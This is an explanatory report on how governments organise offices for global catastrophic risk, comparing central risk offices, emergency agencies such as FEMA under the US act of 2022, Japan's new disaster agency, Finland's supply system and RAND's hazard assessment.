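# Government offices for global catastrophic risk: how they are organised and what they have achieved

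## Catastrophic risks and the government units that deal with them

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event large enough to set back human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are a severe pandemic, a nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and, more recently, an accident with advanced artificial intelligence. Governments prepare for some of these, but mostly one hazard at a time, and almost none has an office with "existential risk" in its name. Various units (offices, agencies or committees with a standing official task) do this work, and most of them spend nearly all their time on smaller hazards. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review that the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction helped to commission, observe that the responsible institutions may not realise that something in their field could become catastrophic.

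### What the terms mean

In an act of December 2022, the United States Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Both definitions are now in the United States Code, under *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The same text defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" more loosely, to include anything that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", whether or not the failure is worldwide. None of the three definitions specifies a death toll. The examples in the text are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, abrupt climate change, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies.

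Sundaram and Mani list several thresholds that scholars have proposed for a global catastrophe. An early book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, set it at a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. Luke Kemp and colleagues set it at a quarter of the population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. Covid-19 killed 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on upper estimates, so it may pass the lowest threshold, but the Foundation's threshold is at least forty times higher than that death toll. Even the influenza of 1918, at its highest estimate of 100 million dead, killed only 5.4 per cent of the world's population. On the two stricter definitions, no modern government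 has faced a global catastrophe, so these units can be judged only on how they handle smaller emergencies.

Scholars define existential risk more broadly than American law does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A worldwide collapse from which the survivors never recovered would be existential for Bostrom but only catastrophic under the statute. The difference matters less to a civil servant than it seems to, because an office that prepares for a global catastrophe is also doing something about extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that many of the dangers could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to cause human extinction alone, and that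 part of the worry is that one disaster leaves the world too weak to deal with the next.

### Why governments tend to underprovide protection

Economists call protection against a worldwide disaster a public good because no country can keep others from benefiting, and one country's safety uses up none of another's. Bostrom draws the usual conclusion that each supplier, even a large nation, captures only a small part of the value it creates and so supplies too little. Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's people could spend $10 billion on a measure that would spare the world an expected $100 billion of harm. If the harm would have fallen evenly, the country's own citizens would gain only $4 billion, less than the measure costs, so the national interest alone would not justify it. Bostrom adds that even a world government would not fully solve this problem, because most of the people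 who stand to benefit have not been born.

The rarity of catastrophes makes the problem worse, because the risk during any one term of office is small. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed in its calculations a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, the risk is 0.4 per cent over a four-year term and 9.5 per cent over a century. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), an Oxford research centre that has since closed, stressed this accumulation in its case for action, but little of it happens within one minister's career. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which many users wear out a shared resource. Societies can learn from experience to overcome the tragedy of the commons, but they have hardly any experience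 of rare catastrophes. In the extreme case, as Bostrom notes, there is no later chance to apply the lesson.

Timing is another problem, because a government pays for a vaccine stockpile this year, while the benefit may come under another government, or never. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews, held in late 2019 and 2020, with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, some of them very senior. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget-holders treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. A former government researcher put more weight on lack of time, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The sample is small and was recruited partly through personal introductions, so it shows what kinds of explanation insiders give but not how common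 each is. The political scientist Daniel Drezner adds that politicians can earn electoral rewards for responding to a crisis but almost no credit for preventing one, since voters rarely ask what would have happened otherwise.

For all these reasons, governments can be expected to provide some protection, but too little. The argument is weakest where one country can act alone at a bearable cost. Bostrom's own example is a defence against asteroids, which any state with a space industry could build. The argument also falls short of justifying the heavy spending on behalf of future generations that some of its users want. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that the case for such spending rests on a premise many people reject, that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those generations never existed. A democratic government can set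 that premise aside, but it would still neglect the safety of people alive now, because the benefits of protection are shared, catastrophes are rare and terms of office are short.

More effort could also do harm. Bostrom warns that leaders could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or to build costly, oppressive security bureaucracies, and that bad attempts at foresight might raise the total risk.

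### Five jobs and five kinds of unit

A unit's mandate is the work its government has formally assigned it, and the powers it has to do that work. Mandates in this field combine five jobs.

The first is to assess which catastrophes could happen, how likely they are and what they would do. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, did this for the United States government. Units also coordinate, getting bodies that each deal with part of a problem to act together, as when the International Asteroid Warning Network's signatories, of which there are at least 71, pool their observations. Some units fund other bodies' work. Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Programme paid for a United Nations project on which organisation would do what after a deliberate release of disease. Others run exercises to rehearse an emergency.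 The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office run tabletop exercises in which American officials talk through an asteroid strike, and had held the fifth by 2025. Last, a unit can scrutinise other people's preparations. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates Joint External Evaluations of countries' readiness for outbreaks. These are voluntary, and Sundaram and Mani report that no one enforces them.

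Whatever a unit's mandate, it matters whether the unit has a budget. With one, it can act on a risk itself, for example by buying vaccines, while a unit that only assesses or scrutinises depends on others being willing to act on its findings.

| Kind of unit | Where it usually sits | Main jobs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Beside the head of government or the cabinet | Assess, coordinate | Resilience staff of the British Cabinet Office |
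| Emergency agency | A ministry or agency with field staff | Coordinate, fund, exercise | FEMA, United States |
| Body for one hazard | A specialist agency | Assess, exercise | NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office |
| Foresight unit | Parliament, a planning staff or an independent commissioner | Assess, scrutinise | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales |
| International body | The United Nations system or a treaty | Coordinate, scrutinise | WHO |

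The categories of government unit overlap. FEMA takes part in the asteroid exercises alongside NASA, and an international body can also be dedicated to a single hazard.

### Why achievement is hard to measure

If a unit does its work perfectly, no catastrophe happens, but most years pass without one even in countries that have no such unit. To credit the unit with anything, one needs to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe that for rare events.

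Astronomers found asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024 and put its chance of hitting the Earth above 1 per cent, which triggered the warning network's procedure. The members shared information with governments and made more observations, and by April 2025 they had ruled out a collision. The network worked as designed but did not change the outcome, because the asteroid would have missed anyway. Its early warning would have been very valuable if the asteroid had been on course to hit.

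Timing also makes it hard to judge whether an office works, because countries tend to reform after a shock. One person Nathan and Hyams interviewed in late 2019 recalled that the United States changed its thinking about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. A government that opens an office just after a disaster will probably not face another for years, whatever the office does, because such disasters are rare. Living through the shock may also help a country cope with the next one. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier exposure to epidemics appears to protect countries in later ones. When a country has both that experience and a new agency, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

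It is also a mistake to confuse a unit's output with its outcome. The output is reports, plans and exercises, and the outcome is less harm, such as fewer deaths, a shorter famine or a power grid restored in days rather than months. For the output to reduce harm, someone has to read the report, a minister has to decide, a treasury has to pay, and the equipment has to work when it is needed. Getting the money can be a serious obstacle in itself. According to one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, who led health security policy at the United Nations, finance ministries have no standard definition of "preparedness" and so reasonably ask what they would be buying. The last step can also fail. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks, required states to build core capacities and plans before 2020. Sundaram and Mani cite findings that many states had applied the rules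 only in part, did not know them well or ignored them, and governments acted more or less independently during Covid-19.

AI has the same gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many measures meant to make society more resilient to AI are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

### What researchers have studied

The review by Jehn and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to collect the literature on resilience to global catastrophe. Its eight authors, including Matt Boyd of Adapt Research in New Zealand, wanted to know which places would best withstand seven hazards: nuclear war, asteroids and comets, large volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, solar storms and pandemics. They did not include AI. A database search in October 2024 found 3,200 documents. Screening cut these to 551 and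 then 147, and a full reading cut them to 75. Because keyword searches miss work that does not use the field's vocabulary, specialists then added 77 documents they knew of, without a common search method, for a total of 152.

Researchers have studied nuclear war and pandemics, especially Covid-19, far more than volcanic catastrophes, cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses. The literature most often describes Australia as resilient, with New Zealand also high, but Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that many of the relevant papers come from a small group that concentrates on those two countries. They decline to rank countries by a single score. A remote island can close its borders to a virus but is far from help when its grid fails, and the available evidence doesn't show how to weigh that benefit against that risk.

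The review's standard of proof was deliberately low. A factor counted if one document mentioned it, whether the support was data, a model or argument alone. By that standard, good government was a source of resilience to every type of hazard. This included state capacity, low corruption, democratic participation, trust and low inequality, which are properties of whole societies and take decades to build. A dedicated office is a much smaller measure, and it appears in the review only as a proposal. Boyd and his frequent co-author Nick Wilson have argued for parliamentary commissioners for extreme risk, but the review does not test whether countries with such a body fare better than those without one. Jehn and colleagues also find that most countries spend little or nothing on preparing for global catastrophes, which leaves little to test.

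Even so, *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, an opinion article Jehn published soon after the review appeared, called on governments to include nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions and continent-wide blackouts in their national risk assessments, to agree emergency trade rules in advance, and to fund trials of foods that need little sunlight or fertiliser. The trade rules and food trials would change what a country can do in a famine. Adding risks to the assessments would do so only if assessments lead to preparation, which is an empirical question.

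### Where opinions divide

Advocates of a central office for extreme risks argue that when a danger falls partly under health, partly under defence and partly under energy, in practice no ministry takes responsibility for it, so someone close to the head of government should. Others would rather give the duty to existing emergency agencies, which already have staff, money and working relations with local responders. A third group thinks the hazards differ too much for either arrangement and wants a specialised body for each, since deflecting an asteroid and containing a virus require different scientists and equipment.

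Supporters of foresight units and of guardians for future generations think politics is too short-term, and want an institution whose job is to look past the next election. Supporters of international bodies start from the public-good problem and argue that if the benefits cross borders, the organisation and funding should too.

A sceptical alternative to all five is that such units are too fragile for their design to matter much. A new leader can close them, merge them or leave their posts empty, and a unit that lasts four years will probably be gone before the rare event it was created to handle.

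Some of the disagreement is about whether the risks have enough in common for one staff to handle them. Some is about power. A unit beside a president or prime minister has influence as long as that leader cares about its work, while a unit created by law has legal protection but may be ignored. The camps also disagree about what is missing. Assessments and foresight should help if governments lack knowledge, but if they lack a reason to act on what they know, another report will change little. In that case, the useful reforms are those that use money, deadlines or legal duties to get officials to act.

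## The case for one central office for extreme risks

Advocates of a central office believe that most extreme risks cut across ministries. If a solar storm destroyed the largest transformers in a country's electricity grid, for example, the energy ministry would have to deal with the grid companies, the health ministry with hospitals running out of generator fuel, the transport ministry with deliveries and the interior ministry with public order. The defence ministry would join them if the cause were a cyberattack or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The ministries' plans would fit together only if somebody had coordinated them beforehand.

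Advocates of a central office also argue that nobody is responsible for extreme risks as a whole. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, observes that many extreme risks are "not clearly under the management of any particular Secretary of State". *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021), a proposal for New Zealand, argues that ministries cannot be expected to fill this gap themselves, because they are busy with daily operations and most do not look for dangers that the government itself creates. It adds that each ministry believes its own risks are important, so none can rank the whole set.

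Covid-19 fits this account less well than its advocates suggest. In both Britain and New Zealand, the health ministry was responsible for pandemic planning before 2020, so the risk did have an owner. But both countries' plans were too narrow and concentrated on influenza. Ord and colleagues note that the British strategy made no plans for a lockdown. Boyd and Wilson note that New Zealand's decision makers had not contemplated closing the border, which became one of their most effective measures. These gaps are a reason to have someone outside the health ministry test its plans, but only a weak reason to move responsibility for pandemics out of the ministry.

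Finally, the advocates want a senior official who works close to the head of government, because an official inside one ministry cannot tell another ministry to change its plans or the treasury to pay for them. This person would need access to the cabinet before an emergency, a budget for work that no ministry wants to fund, and a duty to report at fixed times, so that a government could not quietly let the work lapse. One can accept all of this and still doubt that a single office is the answer, since a committee of ministries might also do the job.

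### Three proposals

In 2019 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published the first report in a series on managing global catastrophic risks. It covered how national governments could understand these risks better, and the University of Cambridge summarised it as 59 practical options, ranging from better risk management to more research capacity. Because these are options, each government must still decide where a unit should sit, whom it could compel, what to spend on it and who should check its work. The report also says that bureaucracies struggle because they adapt slowly to new issues, manage risk poorly, lack technical expertise or fail to imagine what could happen. This diagnosis is useful to the other proposals but also counts against them a little, because a central office could lack expertise or imagination just as easily as a ministry.

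Ord and colleagues give a full design for Britain, borrowed from industry, where companies often organise risk management in "three lines of defence": the people who manage a risk, a central office that supervises them, and an independent auditor. Inside government departments, units of two to six civil servants would manage particular extreme risks from day to day. An initial assessment suggested eight such units, or 16 to 48 people in total. One, in the business ministry, would work on protecting the electricity grid.

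A Government Office of Risk Management, led by a Chief Risk Officer, would supervise these units. Ideally, it would be an enlarged Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the emergency planning team in the Cabinet Office. The Chief Risk Officer could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response. A National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of the government and answerable to Parliament, would make its own assessments and look for weaknesses in departments' plans. It would publish a report alongside each national risk assessment and spending review. It would preferably be funded by an endowment, which a later government would find harder to cut.

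The Chief Risk Officer's power to hold ministers to account is the boldest part of the plan and the hardest to make work. British civil servants answer to ministers, so the officer would need the prime minister's support to use it. Ord and colleagues also propose that the officer report to an Oversight Committee as well as to the head of the department. Either a parliamentarian or the head of the Institute could chair the committee. A parliamentarian seems the better choice, because the head of the Institute would have written the recommendations that the officer had to carry out.

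They estimate that this would cost £8.3 million a year, including improvements to the national risk assessment. A cheaper version would give the auditing to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament but lacks the Institute's expertise. The idea of putting one senior person in charge still has support in Britain, where the House of Lords called for a resilience minister and a Chief Resilience Officer in 2026.

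Boyd and Wilson argued that a New Zealand body should be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. They compared eight possible structures. The risk team in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was already close to power, but it kept its register of national risks secret, and a government could use it for political ends. A Ministry for the Future could gather more experts in one place, but its minister would constrain it and it would struggle to work across other ministries. A team under the chief science adviser might not last. The adviser's earlier series of reports on risk stopped when his term ended and the government changed.

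Boyd and Wilson prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would work with a select committee of Parliament. A law would guarantee the office's funding and specify what the commissioner had to report. The commissioner could also help departmental chief executives with the long-term briefings that New Zealand law requires them to publish every three years. The select committee would oversee the office, and outside experts could check its published analysis. But the office could not compel anyone to act, and Boyd and Wilson concede that governments sometimes seem to ignore the existing commissioner for the environment. They ask that the office be well resourced but do not estimate its cost.

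The two designs rest on different assumptions about why governments neglect extreme risks. If ministers would act once the job was clearly theirs, a Chief Risk Officer could make that happen. If they understand the danger but prefer to spend the money elsewhere, an outside commissioner might embarrass them in public, which an official who works for them is unlikely to do. Boyd and Wilson want the office to be both close to the prime minister and distant from politics. A commissioner would be distant from politics, but they list the office's position outside the core of government as its main disadvantage.

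### What the office would have to achieve

Offices of this size cost little compared with the disasters they are meant to prevent. An office that costs C a year pays for itself if

r × p × L > C

where p is the yearly chance of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the proportion by which the office cuts the expected loss. Take C as $50 million, p as 2 per cent and L as $10 trillion. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real risk. The expected loss is then $200 billion a year, and the office breaks even if it cuts that by 0.025 per cent, or one part in 4,000.

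The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table keeps the cost at $50 million and varies the chance of the disaster and the share of the loss that the government counts. For a country with 4 per cent of the world's people, a share of the loss proportional to its population is $400 billion.

| Yearly chance | Loss counted | Expected loss per year | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 trillion (whole world) | $200 billion | 0.025% |
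| 2% | $400 billion (own country) | $8 billion | 0.625% |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion (whole world) | $10 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | $400 billion (own country) | $400 million | 12.5% |

In the last row the office has to remove an eighth of the expected loss, which is a lot to ask of a small staff. On its own figures, the British plan needs a much smaller reduction. Ord and colleagues put the cost of Covid-19 to Britain at over £300 billion in 2020, based on the rise in forecast government borrowing. If a loss of that size had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, an office costing £8.3 million would need to cut the expected loss by about 0.14 per cent to cover its cost.

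None of this shows that r is above zero. If ministers ignore the office's advice, r is zero however large L is, and r could even be negative if departments stopped preparing because they assumed the new office was doing it for them. A very large L makes almost any measure pass the test, whether or not the measure is useful.

Passing the test also does not show that the office is the best use of the money. Suppose the office cuts the expected loss in the first row by 0.03 per cent. That is worth $60 million a year, so the office passes by $10 million. If spending the same $50 million on disease surveillance would cut the loss by 0.1 per cent, worth $200 million, the government should choose surveillance. An advocate can fairly answer that finding such opportunities is the office's job, but then C must also include the cost of the surveillance. An office that persuaded ministries to spend another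 $1 billion a year would need to cut the expected loss by 0.525 per cent to pass.

### Japan's new agency

The closest real example is Japan's National Disaster Management Agency, which opened on 2 November 2026. Before then, Japan relied on temporary response units drawn from different ministries and had no permanent command centre across departments (Yamaguchi 2026, *Japan launches a new national agency to deal with disasters*). A division of the Cabinet Office did the planning.

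Japan's Disaster Management Agency sits directly under the cabinet. The prime minister heads it, and a disaster management minister, Goshi Hosono, runs it. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *On the Establishment of the Disaster Management Agency* (2026), the authorised staff rises from 220 to 352, in four divisions covering general policy, emergency response, planning and local preparedness. The minister can issue recommendations to the heads of other ministries, who have a legal duty to respect them, but Xinhua's *Japan launches national disaster management agency* (2026) reports that there is no legal penalty for failing to follow them. Ministries keep their own disaster measures. The Prime Minister's Office's *Launch Ceremony of the Disaster Management Agency* (2026) records that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the staff to act as a strong command centre and get the ministries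 moving.

The agency has far more money than the British proposal would have provided. In its *Outline of the Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the Cabinet Secretariat asked for ¥65.2 billion, three times the previous year's ¥21.8 billion, though the government has yet to settle the budget. About half of the increase would go to disaster technology and the industry that makes it, and grants to local authorities would rise from ¥3.5 billion to ¥14 billion. A smaller item of ¥2.3 billion matters more for the idea of a central office. The agency announces priorities, ministries propose projects, and the agency transfers money to those it selects, which may give it influence even over ministries that can safely ignore its recommendations.

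After one month it is too early to say whether this works. In *Japan's New Disaster Agency Faces Test as Control Tower* (2026), the news agency Jiji Press treated it as an open question whether the disaster agency could play a central enough role. On the first day Hosono issued an "emergency request" that people anchor their furniture and store at least three days' water, but this will help only if households comply. Evacuation plans would be a better measure over time. Yamaguchi reports that only 15 per cent of Japanese municipalities have them for older and disabled residents who need help. If that share rises quickly, the agency will have some evidence of better preparation before the next earthquake, although the larger grants may be part of the reason.

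### Finland manages without a single owner

Finland is the main counterexample to this argument, because it has a strong reputation for preparedness but no chief risk officer. The Emergency Powers Act obliges public authorities to prepare for emergencies, and each ministry does so in its own field. In 2013 the government set up a Security Committee within the Ministry of Defence, which brings together senior officials from across the government, the security authorities and business representatives. The committee coordinates and advises but cannot give ministries orders. Parliament has a Committee for the Future for longer-term questions.

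The National Emergency Supply Agency, under the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, does much of the practical work. It keeps reserves of essentials such as grain, fuel and medical supplies, and plans with the companies the country most depends on. A levy on energy pays for most of this through a fund outside the ordinary state budget, so the agency does not have to compete each year with schools and hospitals for money.

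The system's early response to Covid-19 was mixed. In March 2020 the agency could draw on its stockpile of protective masks while other countries were scrambling to buy them, though many of the masks were years old. In April its chief executive resigned after the agency paid intermediaries for Chinese masks that proved unfit for hospital use. A central office might have checked the purchase more carefully, or it might have been just as rushed.

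An advocate of a central office can reply that in Finland a shared threat takes the place of an owner. The country has a border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia and fought the Soviet Union twice during the Second World War, so its ministries have long planned for the same emergency. A committee can coordinate people who already agree on what they are preparing for, but a government whose ministries disagree may need someone with the authority to decide. The Finnish system also developed around war and interrupted supplies, and it is less clear who would notice a new danger that fits neither.

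This reply explains why other countries may find Finland hard to copy, but it does not show that Finland would be safer with a chief risk officer. Finland's experience suggests that a protected fund and legal duties can produce real stocks without such an officer. The £8.3 million in *Future Proof* would pay mainly for officials, who would then have to persuade others to buy the equipment. If a government could afford only one of these reforms, the Finnish fund looks like the safer choice.

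### Whether everyday emergencies crowd out the rare ones

A central office that handles every kind of risk will spend most of its time on the common ones. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat says that before the reform, disaster staff in effect had to suspend their planning while they dealt with a large disaster such as the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake. This happened even though they worked in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The new agency separates planning from emergency response and has more people for both. But the government reserves the right to rearrange senior officials' duties as disasters occur, so a bad year could interrupt planning again.

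The agency's agenda is also national. The largest danger on it, an earthquake in the Nankai Trough off the Pacific coast, could kill 298,000 people on the official estimate, which is far below even the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. In *Latest Developments on the Disaster Management Agency*, Usuda (2026), a member of the panel that advised on the agency, searched the panel's 2025 report and found no mention of nuclear power. Japan has a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, which may explain the omission. The cabinet's later policy says the agency should share knowledge and hold exercises on epidemics and nuclear accidents, but only as complications of another disaster.

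This neglect could be serious, because rare events may account for most of the expected harm. In an invented example, a flood that would kill 500 people has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and a catastrophe that would kill a billion has a chance of one in 10,000. The flood causes 10 expected deaths a year and the catastrophe 100,000, but an office that ranked its work by likelihood would put the flood first. The example illustrates why Boyd and Wilson suspect that national risk registers leave out almost all the risk.

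Both the British and the New Zealand proposals try to guard against this. The National Extreme Risks Institute and the parliamentary commissioner would each work only on extreme risks. Such a body may have little to show when the treasury asks what it did last year, and its staff would seldom take part in a real emergency. The Chief Risk Officer, who would have the power over ministers, would also be responsible for ordinary risks, so the next flood would still compete for the officer's attention. An office that also deals with floods gives rare risks less attention, but its staff learn which plans fail in practice and already know the local officials they would have to call in a catastrophe.

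## The case for using existing emergency agencies: the United States law of 2022

A government can give responsibility for catastrophic risk to the agency that already handles disasters instead of opening a new office. In the United States, that agency is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA employed about 25,000 people in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *FEMA Workforce* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It has ten regions and works with state and local officials after most large floods, fires and hurricanes. A new central office would need years to build such relationships, and would still depend on FEMA to deliver supplies such as water in an emergency.

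The argument also relies on how much disasters have in common. Under the all-hazards approach, a government prepares for the shared effects of many emergencies instead of for each cause separately. Survivors of a nuclear attack, an asteroid strike or a huge eruption need much the same things, so a government that can move, feed and shelter several million people is better prepared for all three. The countermeasures listed in the RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues partly support this, since they include evacuation for all three hazards and food stores for both nuclear war and solar storms. Pandemics fit less well, because they leave buildings standing and make crowded shelters dangerous.

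FEMA also practises for disasters, and federal law requires a national exercise at least every two years (govinfo). The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* describes one in 2018 about a hurricane on the mid-Atlantic coast and one in 2022 about an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, followed by a tsunami and an oil spill. In both scenarios the rest of the country could have sent help, which may not be true in a global catastrophe. The 2020 exercise was about cybersecurity, but FEMA's administrator cancelled most of it because the agency was busy with Covid-19.

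The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* explains that the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security can also ask FEMA to coordinate the response to emergencies outside the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The number and scale of the incidents FEMA supports have grown. Advocates of using existing agencies can cite this as evidence that FEMA is adaptable, but the extra work also leaves it less time to prepare for events that may never happen.

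### From a presidential committee to FEMA

The fullest test of this approach is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the original bill in June 2022, and it would have given FEMA only part of the leading role. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, chaired jointly by a senior representative of the president and a FEMA deputy administrator.

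That August, Peters's committee approved an amended version by voice vote that kept the interagency committee. Congress then passed a version without that committee in the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2022. Instead, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator coordinate the work with senior officials from many other bodies, including NASA and the Departments of Energy and Defense. The final list omits the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, whom the Senate version had included.

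The other changes mostly weakened the bill. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs explained in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) that its version called for a second report on whether the government's plans to keep itself running were adequate for these catastrophes. It also required an unclassified assessment and a public strategy for protecting civilians. The law in the U.S. Code contains none of these requirements.

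Under the U.S. Code, the act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. For example, the Secretary can invite the Department of Energy to a meeting but cannot use the act to make that department protect the electricity grid. The Senate's committee would have had the same difficulty, although other departments would have found it harder to ignore a chair who spoke for the president.

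### The duties and their deadlines

| Duty | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment, reported to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | Expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, analysis of each major threat, and a forecast of how the risk will change over ten years |
| Catastrophic incident annex | None | A strategy to meet civilians' basic needs, added to each federal interagency operational plan |
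| Exercise | One year after the annex | A national test of the strategy, led by FEMA's administrator |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | Actions and legal powers needed to carry out the strategy |
| Final report | One year after the exercise | How officials developed the strategy, and what the exercise taught them |

The act's most serious flaw is that it sets no deadline for the annex. The bill as introduced gave the president one year to send Congress a strategy for protecting civilians. The enacted law made that strategy an annex and dropped the one-year deadline. The deadline for the exercise is counted from the date the annex is finished, so if an administration never writes the annex, the deadlines for the exercise and the final report never take effect.

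The annex would be hard to write. Congress told planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, possibly including energy, water, transport, communications and health care. They must also assume that state and local governments are largely out of action, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or cannot give much help for some other reason. The assumption about local governments weakens the case for FEMA, because its links with them are one of the main reasons to give it the job. Much would then depend on what households and warehouses already held. The act therefore asks for larger domestic supplies of essentials, public alerts when threats are high, and agreements with allies about relief.

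An earlier annex shows that having a plan isn't enough. Under the National Response Plan's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004), federal agencies would send out packages of resources prepared in advance once the Secretary of Homeland Security declared a catastrophic incident. When Hurricane Katrina struck eight months later, the Secretary, Michael Chertoff, did not activate the annex.

Nobody seems to have estimated the full cost of the 2022 act. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the Senate version to have no effect on direct spending from 2023 to 2032 and to change revenue by between zero and $500,000. It did not estimate the discretionary costs, which are nearly all the costs that matter here. These are the money that Congress would have to approve each year for things like planners' salaries and the exercise. The enacted law itself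 provides no money.

### What the RAND assessment found

The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a federally funded research centre that RAND runs. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline. The assessment was meant to inform FEMA's response to the act, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the department's opinion. No separate report from the Secretary to Congress has been found.

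The team searched research databases for unclassified studies of six hazards: supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. For each, they asked how a catastrophe could come about, how bad it would be, how good the evidence was and what might reduce the risk. They looked at four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health. They concentrated on direct effects, which is a limitation for emergency planning. By their own account, a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly.

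The list of six is also shorter than the law seems to require. The act calls for a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely, and for expert advice on emerging technologies in general. Willis and colleagues covered AI and included engineered diseases under pandemics, but they used solar storms only to illustrate their method.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the assessment | Risk over the next decade |
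|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Steady |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact causing global devastation in about 10 million years | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure; natural outbreaks will become more common | Rising |
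| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

The team concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing. The increase comes from hazards that depend on what people do, not from natural hazards. The team linked it to the pace of technological change, immature global governance, failures of human development, and the ways the hazards affect one another.

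The team did not supply the total 30-year estimate. The law requires estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but this condition does not apply to the total. The team argued that the evidence for many of these risks is too sparse for such estimates, and that structured surveys of experts would not make up for this when a risk is new or poorly understood. They also thought ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed.

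A rough calculation supports them on the first point. If an event has a constant yearly chance p, its chance over 30 years is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

This gives 0.2 per cent for a supereruption, with p at 0.0067 per cent, and 0.0003 per cent for the largest asteroids. An estimated 80 per cent chance of nuclear war over a century, with the risk spread evenly, becomes 1 − 0.2^0.3, or about 38 per cent, over 30 years. The lowest estimates stay close to zero. Any total would therefore depend mostly on the choice of nuclear estimate, even before adding pandemics and AI. It would also combine different kinds of event, since a nuclear war would not necessarily become a global catastrophe.

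Even so, a published range would have been useful, because Congress could have seen from it that the two natural hazards with usable figures are probably a small part of the total risk. A treasury choosing between asteroid telescopes and disease surveillance also needs an estimate, even a poor one, because its choice will imply one anyway.

Willis and colleagues recommend in general terms that governments use comprehensive assessments to manage these risks, fund coordinated research, work more closely with other countries, make plans where the evidence is adequate, and adapt their planning where uncertainty will persist. The summary names no responsible agency and sets no budget or date. Waiting for adequate evidence could also delay plans for AI and engineered pandemics, for which the team found very little evidence. The annex avoids this problem because planners can plan for a failed water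 supply without knowing its cause.

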